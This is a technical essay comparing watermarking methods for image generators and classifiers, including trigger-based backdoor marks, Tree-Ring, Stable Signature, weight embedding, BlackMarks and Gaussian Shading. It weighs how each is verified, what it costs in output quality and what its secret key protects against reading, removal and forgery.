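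A dishonest operator can more simply refuse the owner's queries. *Construction-Driven Injection* accounts for a thief who filters out strange-looking prompts, and *Cert-LAS* (2026) shows how an operator could spot triggers in text-to-image models. Its audit first scores a prompt for words that don't fit their context. If the score is high, it generates pictures with and without the suspicious words and compares how much they vary. A trigger that always produces the same QR code should stand out, because ordinary prompts give varied pictures.

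*Cert-LAS* also tests SleeperMark, a later trigger watermark that keeps its pictures varied. The suspicion score was 2.45% based on the pictures but above 95% based on the prompt. An operator who filters out suspicious prompts could therefore block the owner's queries while still serving ordinary customers. Trigger-query detection depends on the suspect service handling the owner's unusual inputs the same way it handles other users' inputs.

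### Generators that take only noise

An unconditional generator, such as one that only generates faces, has no obvious place for a trigger because it doesn't take a picture, as a classifier does, or a prompt, as a text-to-image model does. The software draws random noise and turns it into a picture, and the user may only be able to press a button.

Peng and colleagues conclude that reading a mark in such a model requires access to the model itself, unless the mark is in its ordinary outputs. They reject marking the outputs because it makes the watermark easier to notice, and assume that the owner or a trusted third party has complete access to the suspect model.

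Their owner picks a trigger image $b$ and blends it into the noisy picture $x_t$ before every call to the noise-predicting network, which receives

$$\gamma x_t + (1-\gamma)\,b$$

in place of $x_t$. They train the network to produce a separate set of watermark pictures when it gets the blend, and its usual pictures when it doesn't. An ordinary customer can't do the blending, because the service runs all the steps itself and hands over only the result. Yang, Peng and Jia (2024), in *Embedding Watermarks in Diffusion Process for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, dispense with the trigger, but they still verify the mark from samples generated inside the model.

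The noise itself is an input, though, and Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, put their trigger there. They work with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of generators. One of the networks they mark turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. To make a trigger, the owner overwrites some of the numbers with a constant $c$:

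$$f(z) = z \odot b + c\,(1-b),$$

where $b$ is now a list of ones and zeros and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The random numbers survive where $b$ is 1, and the constant replaces them where $b$ is 0. Ong and colleagues train the generator to print a logo in one part of the picture whenever it receives such a list. They compare the result with the expected picture on a similarity scale that runs up to 1, and treat a score above 0.75 as clear evidence.

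The owner is meant to send these lists to a suspect service, which works only if the service lets users supply the noise. If the service draws its own noise, the owner can't enter the trigger. Letting users choose a random seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed only selects one of the software's usual noise patterns and doesn't let users set the values themselves.

The same idea is more practical for generators that take a picture as input, because the owner can add a patch of noise to a picture and upload it as any customer would. Ong and colleagues also mark two networks of this kind, one that sharpens low-resolution images and another that, among other things, turns horses into zebras.

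Zhao and colleagues use trigger prompts only for text-to-image models. For unconditional generators and those where the user only picks a category, they embed the owner's bits in the training pictures so that every generated picture carries them. The detector then needs only a generated picture and doesn't have to query the model with a trigger.

Wang's "yes" for backdoor marks therefore holds for a generator only if the service accepts an input that can hold a trigger. The models in Wang's experiments don't obviously meet this condition. The function they learn takes a noisy picture and a time, with no prompt, so a customer who only received finished pictures would have no way to send a trigger.

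### Tree-Ring's detector runs the model backwards

In Wen and colleagues' Tree-Ring method, the software draws an array of Gaussian noise $x_T$ as usual and computes its Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(x_T)$. The slow, broad waves lie near the centre of the transform and the fine ones further out. The software then overwrites a circular region $M$ around the centre with a secret pattern $k^*$:

$$\mathcal{F}(x_T)_i = \begin{cases} k_i^* & \text{if } i \in M,\\ \text{the usual Gaussian noise} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

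After transforming the array back, the software generates the picture in the normal way.

The pattern consists of rings because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a pattern with a constant value along each ring looks the same after rotation. Wen and colleagues draw the ring values from a Gaussian distribution so that the noise still resembles the noise the model was trained on. They also tried filling the whole region with zeros, but this is much less like ordinary noise and gives the company only one possible pattern. Independent random values resemble ordinary noise most closely, but rotation scrambles them. Users edit the finished picture rather than the noise, so the Fourier argument was not guaranteed to carry over, but Wen and colleagues found that it did in practice.

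To check a picture, the company runs DDIM sampling in reverse. At each step the network $\epsilon_\theta$ makes an estimate $e$ of the noise in the current picture $x_t$. From this the software works out a clean version $u$, then mixes the two again with slightly more noise than before:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;e + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;u.$$

The result is only approximate, because the procedure assumes that neighbouring steps change the picture by about the same amount. At the end the company has an estimate $x_T'$ of the starting noise, and measures how far its Fourier transform lies from the rings:

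$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|k_i^* - \mathcal{F}(x_T')_i\big|,$$

where $|M|$ is the number of entries in the region. It flags the picture if $d$ falls below a threshold, which it can tune on marked and unmarked examples.

The distance alone doesn't tell anyone how surprising a match is, so Wen and colleagues also compute a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match at least as well. Write $y$ for $\mathcal{F}(x_T')$. They assume that for an unmarked picture the entries of $y$ are Gaussian with mean zero and a variance $\sigma^2$, which they estimate from the picture itself as the average of $|y_i|^2$ over the region. The score is

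$$\eta = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k_i^*-y_i|^2 .$$

Under that assumption, $\eta$ follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared Gaussian variables whose means aren't all zero. The distribution has $|M|$ degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k_i^*|^2$. The p-value is the probability that a number drawn from this distribution is no larger than the observed $\eta$.

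In the main experiments the region had a radius of 10, which encloses about 314 entries. If the ring values are about as large as the noise around them, the noncentrality is also about 314. An unmarked picture then scores about 628 on average, with a standard deviation of about 43. A marked picture would score 0 if the company recovered its noise perfectly, but edits and inversion errors raise the score. A marked picture that scored 400 would still be more than five standard deviations below the unmarked average, with a p-value under one in a million.

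The company doesn't need to know how the customer made the picture to detect the watermark. Wen and colleagues left out the prompt and varied the number of steps used for generating and for checking, and detection still worked almost as well.

The company must have $\epsilon_\theta$, which it calls at every step of the inversion. Wen and colleagues say that only the model's owner can verify the mark, because the inversion requires the model's parameters. They see this as an advantage, since an attacker without the weights can't check whether a series of edits has removed the rings. But everyone else has to rely on a checking service run by the owner.

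The "yes" for Tree-Ring in Wang's table contradicts Wang's own definition, which allows the verifier to query the model but rules out access to the weights and the generation pipeline, both of which Tree-Ring's detector uses. More queries wouldn't help an outsider, because the detector has to turn an image back into noise, and an ordinary image service doesn't do that for uploaded images.

Under Wang's own definition the entry should be "no", because the owner needs the weights to run the detector. One could defend the "yes" on the grounds that a fact-checker could upload the Merz picture to the checking service and get a p-value back without seeing the model, but the fact-checker would be querying the owner's detector.

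Tree-Ring's detector needs model weights, but this requirement is easier to meet than the one for weight embedding, because the weights belong to the company's own model and the company already has them. Weight embedding requires the weights of somebody else's model. When a company builds its service on a public model, such as the version of Stable Diffusion that Wen and colleagues used, anyone can download the weights. Anyone who also had the ring pattern could then check a picture, so the owner could keep verification private only by keeping the pattern secret.

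Adding the mark also requires access. Yossef and colleagues point out that image services typically don't let customers control the starting noise, so a firm building a product on another company's closed image generator can't put its own rings into the pictures.

### Reading a picture or opening the model

Stable Signature's detector runs only the extractor, not the image generator. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a company could let news outlets and art platforms check pictures themselves. The company would have to give them the extractor or access to it, but not the generator. The fact-checker with the Merz picture could use such a detector without involving the company each time.

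Stable Signature also suits an owner who suspects that a service runs a stolen copy of the model. The owner can request a picture of a dog and read the watermark bits from it, and the operator can't filter out the request because it looks like any other. Wang is right to give Stable Signature a "yes", although the method requires less access than Wang's definition allows.

Weight embedding is at the other extreme, and Wang's "no" is correct. The owner has to read the marked layer, which is easy if the suspect has posted the model on a public website. If the suspect offers only an online service, somebody has to give the owner that layer first.

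Ong and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence by building both marks into the same generator. The owner first queries the suspect service with triggers. If the logo appears, the owner uses it as evidence to involve law enforcement and get access to the model, then reads the second mark from the weights. This mark is stored in the plus and minus signs of certain scaling factors. A weight mark alone could be enough once the owner has the model's weights, but the owner would need other grounds for suspicion to obtain them.

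## What the mark costs in output quality

Under Wang's definition, a watermark preserves quality if it causes no visible damage and leaves the model's outputs statistically indistinguishable from those of an unmarked model. The papers that introduced the five methods don't test the second condition. They report several kinds of weaker evidence of quality, and a method can do well on one kind and badly on another.

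### Four meanings of "quality"

A marked classifier usually counts as preserving quality if its accuracy on test pictures is about the same as the unmarked model's. A generator doesn't assign labels, but evaluators can check whether its pictures fit their prompts, often with the CLIP score, which comes from a network trained on captioned pictures. A marked model that put a small logo in the corner of every picture could still score well, because the rest of the picture would still match the prompt.

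Comparing pixels would expose the logo. The evaluator makes the same picture with the marked and the unmarked model, averages the squared differences between their pixels (the mean squared error, or MSE), and converts the average to decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE},$$

where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, and higher is better. At 30 dB a typical pixel is off by about 3% of its range, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

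A watermark can change the FID even when it barely changes the pixels. Fernandez and colleagues tested the watermark from the original open-source release of Stable Diffusion. It had a PSNR of 39.5 dB, which is a pixel error of less than 3 steps on the 0–255 scale, and changed the FID by 0.4. Stable Signature changed the FID by 0.3, although its pixel differences were about three times as large.

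FID depends only on the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of each set's features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A quality test that generates only one picture per prompt can miss a loss of variety. Suppose a marked model picks one picture at random for each prompt and returns it whenever anyone uses that prompt. An evaluator who generates one picture for each of 5,000 prompts will find nothing wrong, because each picture is an ordinary output of the model, but a customer who enters the same prompt twice will notice the repetition immediately.

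The strongest claim is that no test can distinguish the marked model's outputs from an unmarked model's without the key. This rules out returning the same picture repeatedly, but it doesn't require small pixel differences. The marked model can return a completely different picture, as long as the unmarked model was just as likely to produce it.

### Figures for the two image methods

Tree-Ring changes the starting noise, so a marked picture can have a different layout from the unmarked picture made with the same random seed, and comparing their pixels would reveal little about quality. Wen and colleagues instead measured FID, comparing 5,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion with MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They also compared 10,000 pictures from a model trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with ImageNet itself. They averaged the results over five runs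 for each of the three patterns they tried.

| Pattern in the starting noise | FID, Stable Diffusion | CLIP score, Stable Diffusion | FID, ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmarked) | 25.29 | 0.363 | 17.73 |
| Rings | 25.93 | 0.364 | 17.68 |
| Independent random values | 25.47 | 0.363 | 18.68 |
| Zeros | 26.56 | 0.356 | 18.78 |

Wen and colleagues expected random values to do the least harm because they most resemble ordinary noise. On Stable Diffusion, random values did the least harm and zeros did the most. On the ImageNet model, however, random values raised the FID by almost a point, while rings left it slightly below the unmarked figure. Differences this small are a poor guide to which pattern is better. Three older watermarks, which alter the picture after generation, also brought the FID on Stable Diffusion below the unmarked 25.29, although hiding a signal in a finished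 picture is unlikely to make it more realistic.

Yossef and colleagues later measured an FID of 24.85 for Tree-Ring and 24.89 for matching unmarked pictures, again against real photographs. They also compared 10,000 marked pictures directly with 10,000 unmarked ones from the same model. The FID was 5.61, compared with 4.64 between two sets of unmarked pictures (not zero because each set is a finite random sample). Tree-Ring had therefore shifted the pictures somewhat without taking them further from real photographs.

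This is possible because distance from a reference doesn't show direction. If pictures had a single feature, with an average of 0 in real photographs, 5 in unmarked pictures and −5 in marked ones, and the same spread in each, both generated sets would have an FID of 25 against the photographs. Their FID against each other would be 100. Papers that compare generated pictures only with photographs can miss such a shift.

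Lee and Cho (2025), in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented*, trace part of Tree-Ring's effect to a mathematical flaw. The starting noise consists of real numbers, and the Fourier transform of real numbers is symmetric: entries on opposite sides of the centre must be complex conjugates, such as $3+4i$ and $3-4i$. Tree-Ring puts the same value all along a ring, so both entries might be $3+4i$. Transforming such a pattern back produces imaginary numbers, which the diffusion model can't use and the software throws away. The effect is to average each entry with the conjugate of the one opposite:

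$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3+4i)+(3-4i)\big]=3.$$

The imaginary half of the ring pattern disappears, and the noise no longer has the statistics the model was trained on.

Lee and Cho built a version with the correct symmetry. Its FID on Stable Diffusion was 25.06, against 26.42 for the original. They also moved the pattern to the middle of the noise array and added a second key elsewhere in it, so the symmetry may not account for the whole improvement. They give no figure for unmarked pictures in their comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the mark still lowers quality.

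They also tested RingID, a successor to Tree-Ring whose much stronger pattern leaves faint but visible rings in the pictures. Its FID was 27.05, only 0.63 above Tree-Ring's. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary Tree-Ring marking raised the FID by 0.64 and left no visible trace, so a small change in FID can't show whether a mark is visible.

Stable Signature's marked pictures can be compared pixel by pixel with unmarked ones, because the marked and original decoders can both decode the same latent representation. Fernandez and colleagues tested 48-bit messages on their own text-to-image model with prompts from MS-COCO. PSNR averaged 30.0 dB, and the structural similarity score (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical pictures, averaged 0.89. The FID was 19.6, which is 0.3 lower than without the mark. When they tested editing pictures,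 enlarging them and filling in missing regions, PSNR ranged from 31 to 38 dB, and the largest change in FID was a rise of 0.6.

Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that 30 dB is a little low for a watermark. They accept it because a customer sees only the marked image, which needs to look free of flaws but doesn't need to match the unmarked original. As intended, the perceptual loss led the decoder to put its changes in busy textures and leave plain backgrounds alone. An owner who wants a closer match can give the perceptual loss more weight in training, but this increases bit errors.

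These results support Wang's "yes" for both methods on visible damage, but they don't establish that marked outputs are statistically indistinguishable from unmarked ones. Every picture from a Stable Signature model carries the same bits, and Fernandez and colleagues don't guarantee that someone without the extractor couldn't learn to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

### The "no" for weight embedding and backdoor marks

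The other three methods have only classifier results. All three were tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories and ImageNet has a thousand. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. The table gives the share of test pictures that each model labelled correctly.

| Method | Test set | Unmarked | Marked | Wang's quality entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
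| Weight embedding, 256 bits | CIFAR-10 | 91.96% | 92.03% | No |
| Backdoor marks, 100 triggers | CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | No |
| | CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | |
| | ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | |
| BlackMarks, 20 to 50 bits | MNIST | 99.44% | 99.42–99.46% | Yes |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.09% | 92.10–92.28% | |
| | ImageNet | 56.39% | 56.28–56.36% | |

In Uchida and colleagues' main experiment, the error rate on 10,000 test pictures was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. The standard error of each rate is about 0.27 percentage points, so the mark had no measurable effect. Adding the mark by fine-tuning gave an error rate of 7.70%, against 7.66% for the same fine-tuning without a mark. Among the tests that embedded the message during training, the highest error rate was 8.93%, which came from embedding 2,048 bits in a layer with only 1,152 averaged weights.

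The table's figures for backdoor marks come from models that Adi and colleagues trained with the triggers from the start. When they added the triggers to a finished model, accuracy was 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 73.62% on CIFAR-100. The 0.39-point drop on CIFAR-100 was the largest loss they found, and it is smaller than the standard error for that test.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, BlackMarks lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points and sometimes raised it slightly. They attribute the gains to the extra training term, which discourages the network from memorising its training data. The accuracy results do not distinguish BlackMarks, which Wang gives a "yes", from the two methods Wang gives a "no".

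A backdoor mark changes the model's answers on its trigger inputs, but a customer is very unlikely to submit one of 100 secret abstract images. Adi and colleagues show that if training leaves the model's other answers as accurate as before, $n$ triggers among $|D|$ possible inputs raise the overall error by at most $n/|D|$, which is tiny for images because there are so many possible pictures. They warn that a very large set of triggers would reduce accuracy, but their experiments show no clear loss with 100.

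BlackMarks also trains a model to give planned answers to special inputs. Each planned answer is the category of the picture before Chen and colleagues altered it, so it isn't necessarily wrong. That might explain why Wang treats BlackMarks more favourably than backdoor marks. It can't explain the "no" for weight embedding, which doesn't use planned answers.

When Uchida and colleagues edited a trained network's weights directly, the network became less accurate, with an error of 13.00% at the heaviest penalty for wrong bits. That would be a reason to give a lower rating to direct editing, which is a different method.

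Another possible defence is that Wang's table is about generators, and good classifier accuracy doesn't show that a generator's pictures would keep their quality. A classifier reports only the category with the highest score. If a mark changes the scores for "dog" and "cat" from 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.30, the answer is still "dog". A generator doesn't reduce its output to a single category, so a similar disturbance could show up in the pixels. A diffusion model also runs its network many times for one picture, 50 times in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and small errors could build up.

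Even a classifier's behaviour can change when its accuracy barely does. Chen and colleagues attacked their models with pictures altered to cause mistakes. In one attack on the MNIST models, the unmarked model labelled 58.67% of these pictures correctly and the model with a 50-bit mark labelled 75.03% correctly, although the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary digits.

There is some evidence that backdoor marks can harm a generator. For example, Zhao and colleagues saw a loss of detail when they planted a trigger prompt without limiting the changes to the weights. The harm depended on how they trained the model, so it doesn't justify a "no" for every backdoor mark. It also isn't evidence about weight embedding. The original experiments support a "yes" for all three methods on classifier accuracy, but they didn't test the quality of generated pictures. The "yes" for BlackMarks has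 no better support than a "yes" for the other two would have.

### Marks that leave the randomness intact

If a model's ordinary outputs carry a watermark, they can't be indistinguishable from unmarked outputs to everyone, because the owner's detector can tell the two apart. So a workable definition has to specify what someone without the key can find out. Yossef and colleagues distinguish two such guarantees.

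A mark is *distortion-free* if a single output has exactly its usual distribution once one averages over the choice of key. If $P(x\mid p)$ is the probability that the unmarked model answers prompt $p$ with picture $x$, and $P_K(x\mid p)$ is the probability when the company marks with key $K$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_K\big[P_K(x\mid p)\big]=P(x\mid p).$$

A mark is *undetectable* if no efficient procedure without the key can tell marked outputs from unmarked ones, even after seeing many of them. Any benchmark a company could run is such a procedure, so no benchmark can show a loss of quality. A company therefore doesn't have to repeat every test after adding the mark. Google DeepMind built a distortion-free option into its text watermark, SynthID-Text, which it uses in Gemini, and Anthropic has adopted a version for Claude.

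Gaussian Shading, from 2024, applies the idea to diffusion models. Like Tree-Ring, it works on the starting noise and finds the mark again by inversion. In its simplest form, the owner repeats the message until there is one bit for every number in the noise array, then scrambles the bits with a stream cipher, a standard encryption tool that makes them look like coin tosses. Each scrambled bit $c_i$ decides only the sign of a number, and the size comes from a fresh Gaussian draw $g_i$:

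$$z_i = \begin{cases} +|g_i| & \text{if } c_i = 1,\\ -|g_i| & \text{if } c_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

A Gaussian number is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its sign is independent of its size. So if the bits that set the signs behave like fair, independent coin tosses, the array is ordinary Gaussian noise, and the picture made from it has the same distribution as an unmarked picture. To recover the message, the owner estimates the starting noise, reads off the signs, undoes the scrambling and takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit.

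### One key for many pictures

The guarantee for a single picture averages over keys, but a company normally keeps one key for a long time. For example, suppose a model draws cats, half facing left and half facing right, and the company chooses its key with a single coin toss that fixes the direction of every later cat. Before anyone knows the key, a single picture is still equally likely to show either direction, so the mark is distortion-free. But ten pictures in a row will all face the same way, which would happen with an unmarked model in only one of every 512 sets of ten, on average.

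Gaussian Shading has the same problem if the owner reuses the key and the message without adding anything new for each picture. The scrambled bits are then always the same, so every starting array has the same pattern of signs. Take the number at one position in two such arrays. Their signs agree and their sizes are independent, so the average of their product is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i z_i'] = \mathbb{E}|g_i|\;\mathbb{E}|g_i'| = \frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.64.$$

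The average is 0 for ordinary noise. So the two arrays are strongly correlated, and they tend to produce similar pictures with the same prompt.

Yossef and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 60 pictures for each of 60 prompts with a fixed key. They then calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. For 60 pictures, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 60 if they are completely dissimilar. Gaussian Shading reduced the score by 9.1%, and SEAL, which derives part of the starting noise from a caption of the picture, reduced it by 13.2%.

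In a separate test with one picture for each of 5,000 prompts, Gaussian Shading's FID against real photographs differed from that of unmarked pictures by only 0.05%. That test couldn't detect repetition among pictures made from the same prompt. A customer who asks for several versions of a picture to choose from would lose some variety, and the usual quality score doesn't measure that loss.

According to Yossef and colleagues, Gunn and colleagues (2025) had already reported that Gaussian Shading reduces variety when the owner reuses a key. The watermark by Gunn and colleagues avoids this problem with a pseudorandom error-correcting code. The software draws a new string of bits for every picture, rather than reusing a fixed one, and uses it to set the signs of the noise. Each string satisfies a set of rules known only to the owner, such as that three particular positions contain an even number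 of ones. A random string satisfies about half of these rules by chance, while a marked one satisfies nearly all of them, so the owner can recognise the mark even if inversion gets some of the signs wrong.

Someone without the key doesn't know which positions to check, and the strings look like independent coin tosses however many of them there are. This guarantee extends to the pictures because the software computes each one from the noise and the prompt. Anyone with an efficient test for marked pictures could also recognise marked noise by generating pictures from it first. The guarantee is computational, meaning it assumes that no efficient method can find the hidden rules.

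Yossef and colleagues' method uses the key to choose among several candidate pictures. It is distortion-free, but reusing a key still affects the output. With 8 candidates per picture, the FID between marked and unmarked sets was 4.75, close to the 4.64 between two unmarked sets. It rose to 5.04 with 16 candidates and 5.22 with 32, because a fixed key biases the selection more strongly when there are more candidates. Variety among pictures from the same prompt fell by at most 1.2%.

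Tree-Ring has no formal guarantee for a single picture, yet with a fixed key its variety score was 0.4% above the unmarked model's. In Wen and colleagues' main setting, it fixes about 314 Fourier entries of a noise array of 16,384 numbers, whereas Gaussian Shading fixes the sign of every number. A guarantee for a single picture therefore poorly predicts how much variety customers will lose.

Tree-Ring still falls short of Wang's definition. Independent noise would practically never have the same value all along a ring, so even a single starting array differs from ordinary noise. Anyone with the model's weights could also estimate the starting noise of many marked pictures and average the Fourier transforms. The random parts would largely cancel and the rings would remain, so they could detect the mark without the key.

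## What the secret key protects

Someone who averages many Tree-Ring pictures and finds the rings has noticed the mark without the key. They haven't removed it from any picture or put it on a picture of their own. An owner may want a secret key to prevent four different things:

- *Reading.* Only the key holder can recover the message. If the message is a customer number, this also protects the customer, because otherwise anyone could work out which account made a picture.
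- *Noticing.* Only the key holder can tell that a picture or a model has a mark at all.
- *Removal.* Nobody without the key can get rid of the mark without spoiling the picture or the model.
- *Forgery.* Nobody without the key can make an unmarked picture or model pass as marked.

A secret key can protect a watermark in one way but not in others. If a company printed an encrypted customer number in the corner of every picture, nobody without the key could read the number, but anyone could see it, crop it out or paste it onto another picture.

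Wang's definition of keyed security covers reading the message and noticing the watermark, but not removing or forging it. Wang's scheme clearly meets only the part about reading. On CIFAR-10, the signal the detector collects was five times as strong in marked models as in clean ones (0.65 against 0.13), and Wang accepts that an attacker might recognise a marked model from it. The measurement uses the secret matrix, but Wang also accepts in the security proof that an attacker could estimate the added signal from queries alone. Wang still counts the requirement as met because the message stays unreadable without the key.

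The other methods deserve the same standard. Their keys are as follows.

| Method | Secret key | Wang's "keyed" entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | The ring pattern | Yes |
| Stable Signature | The extractor | Partial |
| Weight embedding | The projection matrix $X$ | No |
| Backdoor marks | The trigger images and their planted labels | No |
| BlackMarks | The key images, the grouping of labels into 0 and 1, and the owner's signature | Partial |

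### Stable Signature's two networks

Wang rates Stable Signature "partial", arguing that the key is a decoder that ships with the model and so "anyone with model access has the key". Wang confuses the latent decoder, which adds the mark, with the extractor, which reads it. Fernandez and colleagues give customers the latent decoder and keep the extractor.

The latent decoder alone isn't enough for a customer to read the message, because a different extractor would read different bits from the same picture. The customer may still be able to notice that there is a mark. If the original decoder is public, comparing its weights with those of the customer's decoder shows that somebody has changed them.

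Wang is partly right. The latent decoder adds its message to whatever it decodes, so anyone who holds it can produce marked pictures. But each customer's decoder adds only that customer's message, so customers can't use their own decoders to pose as one another.

A leaked extractor would be much more serious. Fernandez and colleagues found that an attacker who has it can erase the mark with less damage to the picture. The attacker could also put another customer's signature on pictures that no model made and get that customer blamed. Fernandez and colleagues therefore stress that the provider must keep the extractor private.

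All customers share the same extractor, so one leak exposes all of them. To recover, the provider would have to train a new extractor and fine-tune every customer's decoder again. Copies already sold would keep producing the old mark. A company that uses Tree-Ring only has to draw new rings for its next picture.

Giving news outlets the extractor so they can check pictures for themselves creates a risk that one of them will leak it. An online checking service avoids that risk, but anyone who can use the service can also test whether an altered picture still passes.

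By the standard Wang applies to the new scheme, Stable Signature should get a "yes" for reading, provided the extractor stays private. Fernandez and colleagues offer no guarantee for noticing.

### A matrix chosen after the fact

Wang gives weight embedding a "no" in the table and doesn't explain it in the notes. Uchida and colleagues write that the matrix $X$ "can be considered as a secret key" for embedding and detecting the mark. They also require security, meaning that unauthorised people should not be able to access, read or modify the watermark.

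The matrix keeps others from reading the message. Each bit is the sign of a sum whose random multipliers come from the matrix, which only the owner knows, so someone who has the whole model but guesses the matrix gets random bits.

Whether an outsider can notice the mark depends on the kind of matrix. Tying each bit to a single averaged weight adds a peak to the distribution of the layer's weights, which could make an outsider suspicious, whereas a random matrix leaves the distribution almost unchanged. Uchida and colleagues didn't test methods designed to find hidden data, which they leave to future work. By Wang's definition, the "no" is wrong about whether an outsider can read the mark and too strong about whether an outsider can notice it.

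The matrix has a different weakness, which Wang's definition doesn't cover. A dishonest claimant can choose the matrix after seeing the model. To "find" the message 101 in an unmarked model with average weights $w = (0.2, -0.1, 0.4)$, the claimant draws three random rows, multiplies each by $w$, and reverses the signs of any row that gives the wrong bit.

| Random row | Sum with $w$ | Bit wanted | Row the claimant keeps | New sum |
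|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2, -1)$ | −0.4 | 1 | $(-1, -2, 1)$ | 0.4 |
| $(-1, 1, 1)$ | 0.1 | 0 | $(1, -1, -1)$ | −0.1 |
| $(2, 1, 1)$ | 0.7 | 1 | $(2, 1, 1)$ | 0.7 |

The kept rows decode to 101. A normal distribution is as likely to produce a reversed row as the original, so no row looks odd on its own. The claimant can add as many rows as they like, so they could "find" even a 256-bit message in these three weights. The trick works for any message and any model whose weights aren't all zero. Nobody can tell from the decoded bits whether an honest owner adjusted the weights to fit the matrix or a claimant adjusted the matrix to fit the weights.

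Uchida and colleagues point out that an unmarked model is easy to recognise because its values of $y$ are spread out rather than close to the intended bits. This helps an honest owner avoid a mistake, but a cheat can get around it by multiplying the whole matrix by 100. The sum of 0.4 then becomes 40, which makes $y$ practically 1. A judge could rule out matrices with such large entries, but would also have to anticipate other ways of tailoring a matrix.

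It is simpler to require the owner to register the matrix and the message before anyone else could have seen the model. If the owner drew the matrix at random, the bits read from an unrelated model are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever its weights. The chance that all 256 match the message is therefore $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. This calculation needs no correction like the one for Stable Signature's extractor.

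A date alone isn't enough, though, because a cheat could register a matrix with identical rows and a message of 256 ones. Every row would then give the same sign, so about half of all models would "contain" the message. The rules should therefore also prevent claimants from shaping the matrix, for example by requiring them to generate it from a short seed with a public formula.

Wang's scheme has the same problem. Its key consists of a matrix and a codebook that assigns a direction to each of 32 messages. Wang proves that infinitely many keys fit the same marked model and presents this as an obstacle to an attacker trying to recover the original. But it is a drawback in an ownership dispute, because someone with one working key could renumber the codebook and make the model appear to carry any of the 32 messages.

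Adi and colleagues noted in 2018 that the work on embedding watermarks in a model's weights didn't explicitly address fraudulent claims. They added that an owner can use the secret key for such a watermark only once, because anyone who learns the key can remove the watermark. They suggested that their remedy for trigger-based watermarks would also work for weights.

### Sealing the triggers in advance

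Their remedy relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a value $x$, the owner combines it with a random string $r$ and publishes the result, $c = \mathrm{Com}(x, r)$. Nobody can work out $x$ from $c$ (hiding), and the owner cannot later open $c$ to a different value (binding). One can build such a scheme from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The random string is needed because there may be only ten possible labels, and without it anyone could hash all ten and see which result matched $c$.

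For 100 triggers, the owner makes 200 commitments, one for each image and one for each planted label. The owner publishes them somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain, and keeps the images, labels and random strings secret. In a dispute, the owner gives all of these to a judge, who makes three checks:

1. Every planted label is wrong, in the sense that a person wouldn't give it to that image.
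2. Each image and label, combined with its random string, reproduces the published commitment.
3. The suspect model gives the planted labels for nearly all the images.

Someone trying to falsely claim another person's classifier can't record its answers and present them as planted labels, because they wouldn't match the published commitments. If they commit in advance to labels for ordinary photographs, correct labels fail the check that the labels are wrong, and an accurate model will almost never output wrong ones. Their remaining option is to guess labels for abstract images. If the model has ten categories and labels such images at random, the chance of matching the roughly 94 labels that the formal rule requires is about one in $10^{85}$.

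This argument assumes that the model labels images from outside its task at random, and that the claimant chose the images independently of the model. The first assumption matters because a cheat, unlike an honest owner, needn't draw the labels at random. If most classifiers label a certain kind of pattern "bird", a cheat could commit to 100 such patterns with that label and do far better than chance.

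The second assumption is that the owner commits first. A thief who has a copy of the model can also look up its answers, commit to them and wait. Those commitments would be genuine but late, so the owner should publish theirs before releasing the model, and a judge who faces two rival claims should compare the dates.

A successful check reveals the whole key to the judge, who could pass the triggers on to the thief. The thief could then retrain the model to answer them normally. Adi and colleagues accept this risk in a court with a trustworthy judge. For public checks, they suggest planting several sets of triggers and using up one set per check, though a model can hold only a limited number of sets.

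They also sketch a way to prove ownership any number of times without giving the triggers away. The owner starts with about four times as many, say 400, and commits to them all. A hash of the published commitments then determines which ones the owner must open, about half of them. Since the hash depends on the commitments, the owner can't know the selection before making them. Anyone can check that the opened labels are wrong. Each improper item has an even chance of being opened, so a cheat who hid 20 of them would go undetected about once in a million attempts.

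The remaining 200 or so triggers stay sealed. To convince someone that the model gives the sealed labels for the sealed images, the owner uses a zero-knowledge argument, a cryptographic procedure that reveals nothing else. Both sides have to build the model into the calculation, so the person checking needs the model itself, not just a service that answers queries. Adi and colleagues left designing an efficient version as an open problem.

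### Keys that the suspect gets to see

If the suspect model runs on somebody else's server, sealing the triggers protects them only until the owner tests the model, because the server's operator receives every image the owner sends. This applies to Adi and colleagues' method and is a particular problem for BlackMarks.

Chen and colleagues accept no errors in the decoded signature, so the owner has to send all 20 to 50 key images at every check. An operator who logs the queries therefore gets the complete set. The images may also stand out, because Chen and colleagues allowed large changes to the pixels and didn't try to hide them from people.

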